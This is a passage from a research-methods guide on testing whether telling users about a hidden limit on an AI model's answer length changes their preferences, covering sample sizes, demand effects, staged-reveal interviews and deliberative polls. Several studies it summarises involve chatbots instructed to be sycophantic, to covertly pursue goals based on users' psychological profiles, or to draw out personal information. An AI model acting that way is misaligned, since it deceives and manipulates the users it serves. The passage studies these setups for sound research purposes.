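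n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here, d is the expected effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392. If the standard deviation on the seven-point scale is 1.5, this is enough to detect a difference of 0.3 points.

Asking people before disclosure as well as after can reduce that number, because their first answers partly predict their second. If *r* is the correlation between the two answers, adjusting for the first in a regression multiplies the required sample by 1 − *r*². With *r* = 0.7, this gives 392 × 0.51, or about 200 people per group. Subtracting one group's average change from the other's, as in the earlier formula, is simpler but needs more people, about 235 per group, because it multiplies the required sample by 2(1 − *r*).

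These reductions in sample size depend on people answering consistently. If opinion is evenly divided, the 23% rate of changed answers in Jenke and King's surveys corresponds to a correlation of only 0.54, and each group needs about 278 people even with the regression. When the correlation is below 0.5, comparing the groups' average changes is less precise than comparing only their second answers.

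If asking people twice is likely to shrink the effect by 20%, planning for the full effect would also be optimistic. The table includes this reduction, then an allowance for 30% of people not returning for the follow-up.

| Plan, for a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations | People per group |
|---|---|
| Ask once | 392 |
| Ask twice and subtract average changes (*r* = 0.7) | 235 |
| Ask twice and adjust for the first answer (*r* = 0.7) | 200 |
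| The same, if asking twice shrinks the effect by 20% | 313 |
| The same, if 30% don't return for the follow-up | 447 |

A survey with five groups would therefore need about 2,200 people at the start. That may still be too few, because information often changes beliefs much more than preferences. Haaland and colleagues recommend at least 700 people per group, which is enough to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations when each person answers once.

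Making several comparisons also raises the risk of a false positive. If a researcher makes four comparisons at the 5% threshold and none of the messages has any effect, the probability of at least one significant result can be as high as 20%. She should choose the most important comparison before collecting the data. To test whether a reason changes preferences, that is the comparison between the Purpose and Limit groups.

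### Switches in both directions

An average can hide many changes in individual preferences. In this invented example, 100 people choose between longer answers and short ones before and after learning the purpose of the limit.

| | Chose longer after | Chose short after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose longer before | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Chose short before | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total after | 55 | 45 | 100 |

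Support for short answers rose from 40 people to 45, but 35 people changed their choice, 20 towards short answers and 15 away from them. A company that saw only the totals would think its explanation had barely mattered, and might not notice that some users had turned against short answers after reading it.

The researcher needs the same table for the control group before attributing switches to the explanation. Suppose that among 100 people who did not receive the explanation, 12 switched to short answers and 11 switched to longer ones, a total of 23%, as Jenke and King's surveys would suggest. The explanation then accounts for roughly 8 of the 20 switches towards short answers and 4 of the 15 away from them. Its net effect is about 4 people, close to the net change of 5 in the totals, but it seems to have led about 12 people to switch.

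With only 100 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce these rough figures. A larger survey could compare the switching rates more reliably and show whether the users who turned against short answers had guessed a bigger energy saving, distrusted the company, or had something else in common.

The researcher can't tell from the table which individuals changed because of the explanation. If she asks one of the 20 people who switched to short answers what persuaded them, there is about a 60% chance that this person would have switched without reading anything.

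## How can a changed preference be told from a changed answer?

The best evidence that a user's preference has changed is that she acts on it even when she has to give something up, and still does weeks later. A new answer on a questionnaire is weaker evidence. A user who has just read that short answers save electricity may say she accepts them to please the researcher or to look like a decent person, even though her preference hasn't changed. Or the reason may have persuaded her, but she repeats her first answer to seem consistent. Adding a control group that answers twice without reading the reason doesn't correct for the wish to please or to look decent, because only people who have read the reason can respond to it in these ways.

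### Which way each motive pushes the result

A *demand effect* occurs when respondents guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Before the disclosure, a question about the length of answers reveals little about the study's purpose. A user who then reads about electricity and sees the same question again can easily guess that the researcher wants to know whether the reason persuaded her. If she answers to please the researcher, the reason will look more persuasive than it was. In the group that learns about the concealment, users who want to please the researcher would sound annoyed, which would exaggerate people's objections.

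*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give answers that make a person look good, regardless of what the researcher hopes to hear. Few people are embarrassed to want a longer answer until someone mentions the electricity it uses or the harm it could do. The bias therefore mostly affects the answer they give after the disclosure, and makes the disclosure look more effective than it was. Safety limits may be an exception. Someone whose question about poisons was refused probably suspects why, and may be reluctant to complain even before the researcher gives the reason. If she feels the same pressure both times, it will hide some of her dissatisfaction but won't distort the measured change much.

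The wish to seem consistent, by contrast, makes the measured change smaller than the real change. It may explain part of the 20% reduction Jordan and colleagues found when they asked people twice.

### Putting bounds on the wish to please

Researchers can estimate how much the wish to please affects answers by making it stronger. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) told some participants that they expected people who read the instructions to do more of something, such as investing money, than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. The difference between the two groups' averages shows how much participants change their behaviour to meet the researchers' expectations. If the ordinary hints in a study are weaker than these explicit statements, the average answer without any wish to please should lie between the two averages.

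The researchers tried this on 11 standard tasks with about 19,000 online participants. The gap averaged 0.13 standard deviations with the milder statements, and 0.6 when participants were told "You will do us a favor" if they chose more, or less. A World Bank blog post on the method explains that the milder statements are also honest, because each refers only to people who read that version, and the researchers do expect those people to move in the direction it mentions.

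In the survey about short answers, the researcher could add a sentence before the final questions: "We expect people who read this page to be more in favour of short answers than they normally would be." Other respondents would read "less in favour", and the rest would see no such sentence. She would do this in both the Limit group, which learns only that the limit exists, and the Purpose group, which also learns that it saves electricity. In the invented results for that survey, learning the purpose raised acceptance by 0.6 points. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, a gap of 0.13 standard deviations is about 0.2 points, which gives these figures:

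| Average change in rating | Told "less in favour" | Told nothing | Told "more in favour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose group | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Limit group | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The lowest plausible effect of the purpose comes from comparing Purpose respondents who read "less" with Limit respondents who read "more". The highest comes from the opposite comparison:

Lowest = 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4

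Highest = 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8

The wish to please therefore couldn't account for the whole 0.6 points. With the stronger wording, a gap of 0.6 standard deviations would be 0.9 points, and the range would run from −0.3 to 1.5, so the researcher could no longer rule out that the reason had no effect.

De Quidt and colleagues think the milder wording is enough for most studies because it is already more explicit than the hints participants usually get. That seems right for a survey that states the purpose in one plain sentence, but it would be less safe for one that opens with a page about the company's commitment to the environment.

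Small effects are hard to defend even with the milder wording. If the purpose raises acceptance by 0.2 standard deviations, subtracting 0.13 leaves 0.07. To distinguish that from zero, the researcher would need about 3,200 people per group if each person answered once, or about 1,600 if she adjusted for their first answers.

The method can also be used without extra participants. De Quidt and colleagues had some people do a task twice, first without any statement and then with the strong wording. The gaps between their two responses were similar to those between separate groups. About 65% of participants moved in the direction the researchers had asked for, 30% did not move, and 5% moved the other way. The method still works when a few people move the other way, but it would fail if they outweighed those who moved as asked. A survey could do this by repeating its main question at the end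 with the added sentence.

The researcher could also give everyone the same sentence. Both groups would then feel similar pressure, so subtracting one group's average from the other's should remove most of its effect. In an experiment on whether pay makes people work harder, this method gave results within 10% of the ordinary estimate.

### How much do people try to please?

Mummolo and Peterson (2018) report in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* that giving participants information about the hypothesis made little difference, on average, to the effects measured in political surveys. They repeated five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 people, including one that tested whether people prefer news from an outlet that favours their party. Some participants received a hint about the hypothesis or a full statement of it, and in one survey some read that the researchers expected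 the opposite result.

In a tougher test, Mummolo and Peterson offered some participants 25 cents if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, the offer increased the effect in one experiment by 14 percentage points. It made no detectable difference in samples from a commercial survey company.

Gaurav Sood offers a less comforting explanation in *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren’t paying attention*. Telling people the hypothesis raised the share who could later identify it by at most 25 percentage points, and mostly by less than 10 in the commercial samples. People who ignore the hypothesis can't act on it, but they would probably also ignore the reason for a limit on an AI system. Careful readers are the ones whose preferences might change when they learn the reason, and they are also the most likely to guess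 what the researcher wants.

Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, conveyed the hypothesis more successfully to their 2,252 participants. In one experiment, people divided a dollar between themselves and a stranger. Of those who read that the researchers expected more giving, 57% later said the hypothesis was that people would give a large share, compared with 7% of those who read the opposite. Yet the two groups gave 35 and 31 cents on average, and people who read neither statement gave 32. These differences were not statistically significant.

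The statements changed the beliefs of only about half the participants. If those people account for the whole four-cent gap, they changed their gifts by about nine cents each. The estimate is too uncertain to rely on, but it shows how an average across all participants can understate the response of those whose beliefs changed.

Another of the three experiments resembled a before-and-after survey. Participants rated a social group on a 100-point scale before and after an intervention meant to change their attitudes. Learning the hypothesis changed the average shift in their ratings by less than half a point.

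Despite their paper's title, Woodley and colleagues found results close to those of de Quidt and colleagues. Across the three experiments, the two opposite statements moved answers by 0.07 and 0.05 standard deviations, a total gap of 0.12. Woodley and colleagues conclude that demand effects in studies like theirs are typically smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. Demand effects of that size matter little in a study of a large effect, but the survey about short answers was planned to detect an effect of only 0.2.

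Older research found larger and less predictable effects. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies. On average, people who knew the hypothesis moved towards it by 0.21 standard deviations, but the analysis suggests that the effect in a new study could range from 0.89 towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it. Most of these studies tested students in person, and Woodley and colleagues note that the effects were smaller online. Researchers should therefore be more concerned about these effects when they study users in person than when they do so online.

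The wish to please may mislead researchers most when a reason has no real effect. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) used the strong "favor" wording to push the two groups in an experiment in opposite directions. They could not erase or reverse any well-established effect among 236 students or in two online samples of more than 700 people each. But in both online samples they could create a statistically significant effect where there should have been none. Their wording was much stronger than anything in an ordinary survey. Still, a company that surveys many thousands of users could find a small but statistically significant improvement after giving an explanation that persuaded nobody.

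In their review *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects and that bounds work well where doubts remain. That is a fair reading of the online studies, as long as the only worry is that people want to please the researcher.

### When one answer looks more decent

Mummolo and Peterson's findings offer only limited reassurance about questions with a morally approved answer. They treat social desirability as a separate problem and say that some topics may be more vulnerable to demand effects than those they tested.

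Bounds can fail to reveal the effect of people wanting to look decent. Suppose everyone in the Purpose group adds half a point to their rating to avoid seeming wasteful. The averages for "more in favour" and "less in favour" both rise by half a point, so the gap between them stays just as narrow. People in the Limit group haven't heard about electricity, so they have no reason to add anything. The calculated range of 0.4 to 0.8 points would then be half a point too high, and the true effect would be between −0.1 and 0.3.

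People also seem to oblige researchers more when morality is involved. Among the 11 tasks that de Quidt and colleagues tested, the milder statements had the most influence on sharing money with a stranger, repaying somebody's trust, and responding to a possibly unfair offer, with gaps of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. If saving electricity feels like a similarly moral matter, the low end of the range in the example would fall from 0.4 points to about 0.2 to 0.3, before allowing for people's wish to look decent.

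De Quidt and colleagues compare their results with five earlier studies of giving, four of which varied how anonymous the givers were. Changing the conditions in these studies reduced giving by about 21% on average. This suggests that some generosity is for show, although critics of two of the studies argue that the unusual secrecy was itself a hint that the researchers expected people to be selfish.

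One experiment by Woodley and colleagues posed a moral question. Participants imagined being a vet who infects animals with diseases to find cures, and decided whether to quit. Learning the hypothesis made no detectable difference to their answers. But a decent person could defend either choice, whereas few people want to say they would waste electricity or that an assistant should help someone cause harm.

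Moral pressure can also provoke resistance. Woodley and colleagues describe a study in which regular players of violent video games downplayed their own aggression when they thought the researchers wanted to link it to the games. Someone who depends on an AI system for her work might likewise exaggerate her objections if survey questions make her feel accused of wasting energy or wanting something dangerous. A disclosure would then look less persuasive than it was.

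### Letting the answer set the assistant

A user has more reason to state her preference honestly if her choice will affect her. Before she chooses between short and longer answers, the researcher could tell her that her own assistant will follow her choice for the next week. She could still choose short answers to look considerate, but she would then have to work with them.

In a before-and-after study, both choices need to have real consequences. The researcher can announce at the start that she will pick one of the two at random and carry it out. Neither setting should be the default, since people often leave a default alone whether or not they like it. The assistant could also let users switch back during the week and record when they do. The questionnaire would miss, for example, a user who chooses short answers on Monday and switches to longer ones on Tuesday.

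In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) used a lottery to give answers consequences. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions, such as how much money to give away, and discussed six or seven of them with a chatbot for about three minutes each. In about half of these conversations, the chatbot had instructions to be more *sycophantic*, that is, to give more support to whatever the person was already inclined to do. After each conversation, people rated how useful and enjoyable it had been and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a random 1% of participants.

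The table shows how each difference between chatbots affected the answers.

| | More sycophantic instructions | Newer model instead of older one |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness rating | −0.07 points | +0.18 points |
| Enjoyment rating | −0.03 points | +0.12 points |
| Share who wanted the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.6 percentage points |

The ratings and the choices agreed in direction, although the 1.5-point drop was not significant at the usual 5% level. Ordinary ratings were evidently not misleading here. But participants knew only that chatbots might differ in style, so neither choice made them look better. Ratings might be less trustworthy once people know that one option saves energy. To test the effect of disclosure, researchers could tell a random half of participants, just before they choose, that the chatbot had instructions to support their views.

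The consequences were also slight. The 1% is about 15 people, and each choice had roughly a 1 in 500 chance of affecting one short conversation. Carrying out many more choices would have interfered with the random assignment of chatbots. A study of answer length could avoid this by carrying out everyone's choice after the last question, but people would then have had different experiences before any follow-up.

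Small stakes may do little to discourage people from pleasing the researcher. De Quidt and colleagues found that participants responded about equally to the researchers' expectations whether the money was real or imaginary, but most tasks involved only about a dollar. In a tiring button-pressing task, the strong wording influenced people about 3.5 times as much when their pay didn't depend on their score as when it did. Giving users short answers about their own work for a week is probably a better test than one conversation about a researcher's puzzle.

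According to the World Bank post, participants in these online experiments never meet the researchers and expect no further dealings with them. But when a company surveys its own customers, a subscriber may exaggerate her annoyance at a limit in the hope that the company will remove it. She gains nothing by exaggerating if her answer affects only her own assistant.

A user may choose one thing for herself and want another for everyone. Her own short answers save a negligible amount of electricity, so she may sensibly keep long ones while supporting a limit that applies to all users. This may partly explain why more people support saving energy than accept shorter answers to do it. To measure both preferences, the researcher could let each person choose an answer length for herself, then put people into groups of 21 and let a majority vote set the length for the whole group. If many people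 vote for short answers but choose long ones for themselves, they may be willing to give something up only when others do too.

Before most of the decisions in their experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants whether they would rather talk to a chatbot about that decision or a later one, which kept the total number of conversations fixed. Similarly, a researcher could give users ten long answers a week and see which requests they use them for.

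Conlon and Schwardmann also paid 25 cents for accurate guesses about what other participants had chosen. People may be franker about others than about themselves. If 70% of users say they would keep short answers but they guess on average that only 40% of others would, some may be attributing their own reluctance to others. But they may simply think poorly of other people, so this is only a rough check.

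### Asking again later, in disguise

An answer given out of politeness may last only as long as the conversation with the researcher. To check, she could ask about short answers again a few weeks later, in what looks like a general survey about the assistant. She would include questions about its speed, tone and price alongside the one about length, and would not mention electricity until the last page.

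A researcher could send a disguised follow-up survey to a random half of the participants and an openly labelled one to the other half. Suppose learning the reason shifted answers by 0.6 points on the first day, and the effect is now 0.4 points in the open follow-up but 0.2 in the disguised one. Half of the effect that seemed to last would then depend on people knowing what the survey was about. The open follow-up also reminds people of the reason, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean they were pretending.

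The wish to seem consistent can make a change look more lasting than it is. A user who said on the first day that she accepted short answers may say so again because she remembers her answer. Mummolo and Peterson describe a 2012 study of whether political messages have lasting effects, in which Druckman and Leeper dealt with a similar problem by asking one key question only in the final survey, so participants had no earlier answer to stick to. In the study of short answers, some people could read the reason on the first day but not answer the main question again until the follow-up.

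The researcher can also disguise her purpose on the first day with a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between two products that differ in several ways. A user might choose between a fast assistant with short answers for £10 a month and a slower one with long answers for £8. From many such choices, she can work out how much each feature matters. Mummolo and Peterson note that researchers like this method partly because the other features hide the one they are studying. If people who know about the electricity choose short answers more often than people who don't, the reason has probably affected how they weigh length against speed and price.

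The researchers can do all of this without lying. The consent form can say that they will send several surveys about the assistant and explain the full purpose at the end.

The last page of the disguised survey should ask whether people remember the reason for the limit. Those who have forgotten it may have meant their first answer, and a notice in the product might bring the effect back. Those who remember it but want long answers again may have been polite on the first day, or may have learned from two weeks of short answers how much they missed. The assistant's records could help distinguish these possibilities, for example by showing whether a user kept asking for more detail.

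## How can an interview reveal the reason in stages?

In a *staged reveal*, an interviewer discloses the hidden facts one at a time and asks questions after each. A user might learn first that her assistant limits its answers, then why, and then that the company never told users. After each fact, she says what she wants. Twenty such interviews can show what people had assumed the reason was, which fact changed their minds, and on what conditions they would accept a limit. They may reveal conditions that the researcher hadn't thought of and would have left out of a questionnaire. Twenty interviews are too few, however, to show how common any reaction is.

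The interviewer needs to ask people what they noticed before telling them anything. In *Just Between Us?* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2026), 20 pairs of people played a card game with a robot character on a screen. In one of two games, the robot secretly named its card to one player through an earpiece, which also gave away the other player's card. Before disclosing the earpiece, the interviewer asked the other player about anything unusual. One of these players had noticed nothing, while another remembered that the opponent "was suddenly winning more rounds". If the interviewer had disclosed the earpiece first, both might have said they had suspected something.

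After the disclosure, one player felt "severely cheated" but went on to suggest less noticeable signals, such as tapping a finger. Another imagined a doctor and a robot communicating secretly to avoid alarming patients. These players may have minded the unfairness of the game more than the secrecy. A single question about whether hidden channels are acceptable would not have shown this.

An interviewer can also link a change of mind to a particular answer. Smith and colleagues held 12 interviews while designing their warnings about manipulative chatbots. The moderator asked the participant what they thought the assistant had been trying to achieve, then scrolled back to a message from before the first warning and asked whether it read differently now.

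### A month with "Day"

The fullest staged reveal so far is in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), where 22 adults chatted with a companion chatbot called Day for about a month, in roughly 192 sessions. Participants had to spend only 40 minutes with Day in total, but averaged 3.4 hours.

Participants knew that Day was an AI imitating a human. They didn't know that before each session another language model read their whole chat history and wrote a psychological profile, a list of shared memories, and goals for the next conversation. Day also followed one of two strategies. One was to keep digging into the same subject, and the other was to change the subject often and say when it was bored. The researchers switched strategies on fixed dates, so 18 of the 22 people experienced both.

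The interview that followed took about 40 minutes.

| Stage | What participants saw | What the interviewer asked |
|---|---|---|
| Their own chats (20 minutes) | Their complete history with Day | Which moments stood out, and why |
| Other people's chats (10 minutes) | Anonymous excerpts from other participants' conversations | Whether Day behaved similarly with them, and whether this changed their view of it |
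| The strategy (10 minutes or more) | The profile, advice on how to talk to them, memories and goals | Whether past conversations looked different, whether the material felt accurate, invasive or helpful, and whether they would have liked to know from the start |

The disclosure changed how all 22 participants saw their earlier conversations, but not in the same way. Yun and colleagues report that it empowered some and left others disenchanted, but they don't say how many were in either group. Some participants fit neither description. One woman said the disclosure made her think Day was "the mastermind of our conversation", but also that seeing its plan would help her organise her replies. One man liked that Day had goals but would rather not have known, because he would keep looking for "hooks". Another participant thought the strategy mattered no more than how a vacuum cleaner works.

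Half of the 22 participants were more critical, in hindsight, of moments when Day had seemed to respond to a hint, because it had often just been following its strategy. Sixteen still credited it with adapting to them, so at least five people were in both groups.

After the reveal, 12 of the 22 participants wanted limits they could set themselves, such as telling Day to "stop digging so deep on days I'm tired". This is the study's clearest evidence about what people want from a chatbot, but it doesn't show that the reveal changed their preferences. Half of the participants had felt that Day sometimes had its own agenda, and some of them may have wanted such limits before the reveal. The interviewer also adapted the questions to each person's reaction, so the other ten may not have opposed the limits.

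The stages do not separate the effects of different facts either. In the last stage, participants learned that Day had a strategy, what it was for and that the researchers had hidden it. Some may have known part of this already. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) describes a separate interview in which 19 of the same people saw what an AI had inferred about their values from their chats with Day. Anyone who did that interview first would have been less surprised by the profile.

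Yun and colleagues recommend "translucent design", which lets users see how the system works when they ask. That would suit both the woman who wanted to see the plan and the man who didn't. But users can only ask about a limit if they know it exists. An assistant that limits the length of its answers could display a brief note about the limit and give the reason to anyone who clicks on it.

### Career advice from a shaman

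Learning the truth about an AI system had less effect in *AI Fortune Teller* by Kwon, Yoo and Kang (2026), which describes a video artwork. Seven people in their twenties and thirties asked what they believed was an AI for career advice. The answers came from a *mudang*, a traditional Korean shaman, who had read each person's future from their name, photograph and date of birth. The team used ChatGPT to make his readings sound like an AI's, and someone in another room sent them as chat messages.

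The interviewer asked participants whether the advice was useful and how they thought the system worked, then revealed the shaman. The interviewer then asked whether their view of the advice had changed, or any decision they had considered because of it. All seven kept their original view. They said the decisions were theirs to make, whoever or whatever had advised them.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the interviewers asked about different things. Kwon and colleagues asked about the advice, which people can judge by whether it makes sense to them. Yun and colleagues asked about past conversations, and learning why someone kept asking questions changes how people see those conversations. Most of Day's users also kept part of their original view, that Day had adapted to them.

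The disclosures also differed in how personal they were. Participants learned that a shaman had written a few messages in one session. He was a surprising source, but as far as they knew he had no hidden plan for them. Day's users learned that a system had spent a month pursuing goals based on their guilt, anxieties and ambitions.

The choice of participants probably matters most. Kwon and colleagues picked acquaintances who they knew had no reservations about consulting a shaman, because the deception might have upset a devout Christian, for example. This excluded the people most likely to change their minds. The participants were also on camera, where few people would want to admit that a shaman had fooled them. And there were only seven participants. If one in five people like them would change their view, a group of seven would include no one who would about 21% of the time.

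Neither study involved a limit. A user who learns why her assistant gives short answers may react in both ways, finding the answers as useful as before but seeing the company differently. The interview should ask how useful she finds the answers and how she sees the company.

### An interview about short answers

In the running example, the participant would first use an assistant with a 100-word limit for a week. She would bring her saved conversations to the interview, which could go like this:

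| Step | What the interviewer says |
|---|---|
| Free description | "Please show me a few answers that stood out. What did you notice about them?" |
| Guess at the reason | "Why do you think the assistant answers the way it does?" Then, if she hasn't mentioned length: "Why do you think the answers are about this long?" |
| Preference | "For questions like these, would you be for or against the assistant continuing to give answers of about this length?" (1, strongly against, to 7, strongly in favour) "Why?" |
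| Strength | "How much does this matter to you? Would you wait longer, or pay more, to get the length you want?" |
| The limit exists | "The assistant limits its answers to 100 words. Does that change how you see the ones you showed me?" Then the 1-to-7 question again. |
| Its purpose | "The company set the limit to reduce electricity use. It saves about 30% per answer. What do you make of that?" Then the 1-to-7 question again. |
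| The concealment | "The company did not tell users about the limit while they were using the assistant. What do you make of that?" |
| Preference again | The 1-to-7 question, then: "Does it depend on what you are asking about? Is there anything the company could do that would change your answer?" |
| Counterfactual | "Suppose the limit saved no electricity. What would you want then?" |

The free description comes first because any question about length would tell her what to look for. The 30% is an invented figure.

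One user's answers might look like this:

| Moment | Rating | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before any disclosure | 3 | "They feel a bit curt." |
| After learning of the limit | 2 | "So it had more to tell me." |
| After learning its purpose | 5 | "That's fair for quick questions." |
| After learning of the concealment | 4 | "They should have said so." |
| If the limit saved nothing | 2 | "Then I'd want the full answer." |

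A survey of her ratings only at the beginning and end would record a rise of one point. The interview shows that the purpose raised her rating by three points and the other two facts each lowered it by one. She also has two conditions: the company tells users about the limit and doesn't apply it to her longer questions.

Her answer to the counterfactual question matches the rating she gave when she knew about the limit but not its purpose, which suggests that the energy saving persuaded her. If she had said 5, she might have come to like short answers while talking about them, or she might have been agreeing out of politeness. This check is useful but only rough, since people can be wrong about what they would want in an imagined situation.

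### Comparing the answers before and after

To analyse the interviews, researchers compare each person's first and last answers and assign the pair a category, or *code*. They need to distinguish understanding a reason from wanting something different because of it.

| Before | After | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd like longer answers." | "I see why they do it, but I'd still like longer ones." | Understands the reason, same preference |
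| "I'd like longer answers." | "Short is fine for facts, not for advice." | Now accepts the limit on a condition |
| "Short is fine." | "Short is fine, but they should have told me." | Same preference, objects to the concealment |
| "I've never thought about it." | "Keep them short." | Preference formed during the interview |

Yun and colleagues used a similar rule. When someone only acknowledged one of Day's suggestions, the researchers recorded just an intention on Day's part. When the person acted on it, for instance by visiting a bookshop, the researchers also recorded an action by that person.

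Coders who expect the disclosure to change people's minds may see changes that aren't there. They can guard against this by coding each answer separately, in random order, before matching the answers into pairs. Coders will still be able to tell that an answer mentioning electricity came after the disclosure, so somebody else should remove such phrases before the coders judge what the person wants.

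At least two people should code every answer independently. Yun and colleagues did this and discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus, but chose not to calculate how often they had agreed. That is reasonable for exploring ideas. A researcher who wants to report how many people changed their preference should publish a measure of agreement such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

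Suppose two coders each judge that 10 of 20 people changed their preference, and they agree on 16 of the 20. They would be expected to agree on 10 of the 20 by chance, so κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. They disagree enough that they should clarify their definitions and try again.

### Consent, debriefing and withdrawal

Participants can't agree to everything in advance if the researcher has to hide something from them. *Incomplete disclosure* means leaving facts out, while deception means telling people something false. Radford University's *Deception in Research* illustrates incomplete disclosure with a quiz whose participants don't know that the researchers are studying background noise. The interview about short answers needs only incomplete disclosure. The fake career adviser involved deception, including a 33-item questionnaire that nobody used.

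Researchers can use the consent form to tell people that they will not explain some parts until the study has ended, as Brown University advises. The US federal rule reproduced in Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions* exempts a low-risk study that deceives people about its purpose only if they agree beforehand to be unaware of it or misled about it. The regulations, set out in the eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, cover research that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate. They may not cover a company that interviews its own customers, though it could follow the same rules voluntarily.

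Some facts are too important to withhold. According to the University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024), researchers should not deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. A 100-word limit on answers to everyday questions probably passes this test. It might not if participants relied on the assistant for medical advice, because the limit could cut out a warning. The researcher should therefore ask them to get that advice elsewhere. Day is a harder case because its users had consented to researchers analysing their chats, but some might have declined if they had known the system would write psychological profiles of them.

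The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to explain any deception as early as feasible, preferably when each person finishes taking part, and to let participants withdraw their data (quoted in Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials*). BYU's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* adds that the explanation, or *debriefing*, should cover the study's true purpose, what the researchers withheld and why.

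A staged reveal tells participants about the hidden limit during the interview, so early participants may tell later ones about it. Yun and colleagues recruited through people's contacts, which makes this more likely. A researcher studying a hidden limit would do better to recruit people who don't know one another.

The right to withdraw can also affect the results. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), participants could withdraw their data as soon as they learned the study's full purpose. Those who withdraw are probably the most annoyed, as with people who skip a follow-up survey, so researchers should report how many withdrew and at which stage.

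### Small samples and no comparison group

Day's users were mostly students and young professionals, so the 12 of 22 who wanted their own controls can't represent users in general. Even if the 22 had been chosen at random, the share of all users who want their own controls could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 73%.

Demand effects are another risk, especially in person. One of Day's users said she told it more about herself than she otherwise would have because she thought the research was about values. It would help to use an interviewer who doesn't work for the company and to have participants enter their ratings on a screen the interviewer can't see. Researchers can also collect the first and last answers in writing. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), participants answered the same open questions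 at least a week before and at least a week after using a chatbot, without knowing the study was about privacy.

An interview can even create the preference it is supposed to measure. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) interviewed 12 people in Britain about home energy while they helped to build AI agents that would answer on their behalf. Several thought their agent's answers were better than their own, and some adopted its view. One man who had opposed automated control of his appliances decided, after reading his agent's answer, that he objected only to other people controlling them. He may have thought so all along or formed the view only then. An interviewer who sums up what a user seems to mean could have the same influence, so it is safer to repeat the user's own words.

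A staged reveal also lacks a control group, so half an hour of talking about short answers may account for part of any change. The interviewer can partly address this by asking for the rating twice before disclosing anything, at the start and again after the participant guesses the reason, to see how far talking alone moves it. Another option is to randomly assign half of the participants to a control group, who discuss the same answers for the same length of time but learn about the limit only after their final rating. With 15 people in each half, this comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 1.5 points or more on the seven-point scale.

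## Does deliberation yield a better-informed preference, and should it count for more?

Deliberation gives people somewhat better-informed preferences. These should count for more when a decision affects everyone and people's first answers rested on a mistake. They can't replace the first answers, though, because most users of an AI system will never deliberate about it in this way.

The surveys and interviews described so far gave people a few facts at most. A user who reads that short answers save electricity hasn't heard anyone argue that the company should buy cleaner power instead, and she can't ask an expert whether the saving is large. A *deliberative poll* lets people do both. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to learn what a representative sample of the public would think about an issue if it had the time and resources to consider it more deeply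 (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026, *DeliberationBench*).

### A weekend of discussion

In October 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta, the company that owns Facebook, held a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should behave. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe the main steps:

1. A polling firm surveyed about 16,000 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. It divided those who were interested in taking part into a group that received an invitation and a control group that didn't.
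2. Participants received briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee had checked the materials.
3. Small groups discussed the proposals by video. Software managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet members to talk and moved the group from one proposal to the next.
4. Each group wrote questions for a panel of experts with competing views.
5. Participants and the control group answered the survey questions again.

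In total, 1,545 people took part in the discussions, and 1,108 people in the control group completed both surveys. The firm assigned people to the two groups at random, but only 39% of those it invited to the discussions took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be more willing to change their minds than people who only fill in a questionnaire, so the comparison is weaker than in an ordinary randomised experiment.

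### Using old conversations without telling the user

Participants rated most proposals from 0 to 10. In both Brazil and the United States, the largest change relative to the control group was on the proposal that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve her experience "even if the user is not informed".

| Country | Participants before | Participants after | Participants' change | Control group's change | Difference |
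|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 | 4.02 | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 | 3.23 | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | 5.04 | 4.34 | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

The German difference was not statistically significant. In the control group, which answered twice without discussing anything, the drop was about half as large in Germany and more than a third as large in the United States. (The control group's changes are calculated from the other figures by subtraction.)

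Another proposal would let chatbots use past conversations if users knew about it and could see and delete their history. Relative to the control group, support rose by 0.99 points in Spain, 0.57 in Brazil and 0.51 in the United States. Germany's rise of 0.33 was not significant.

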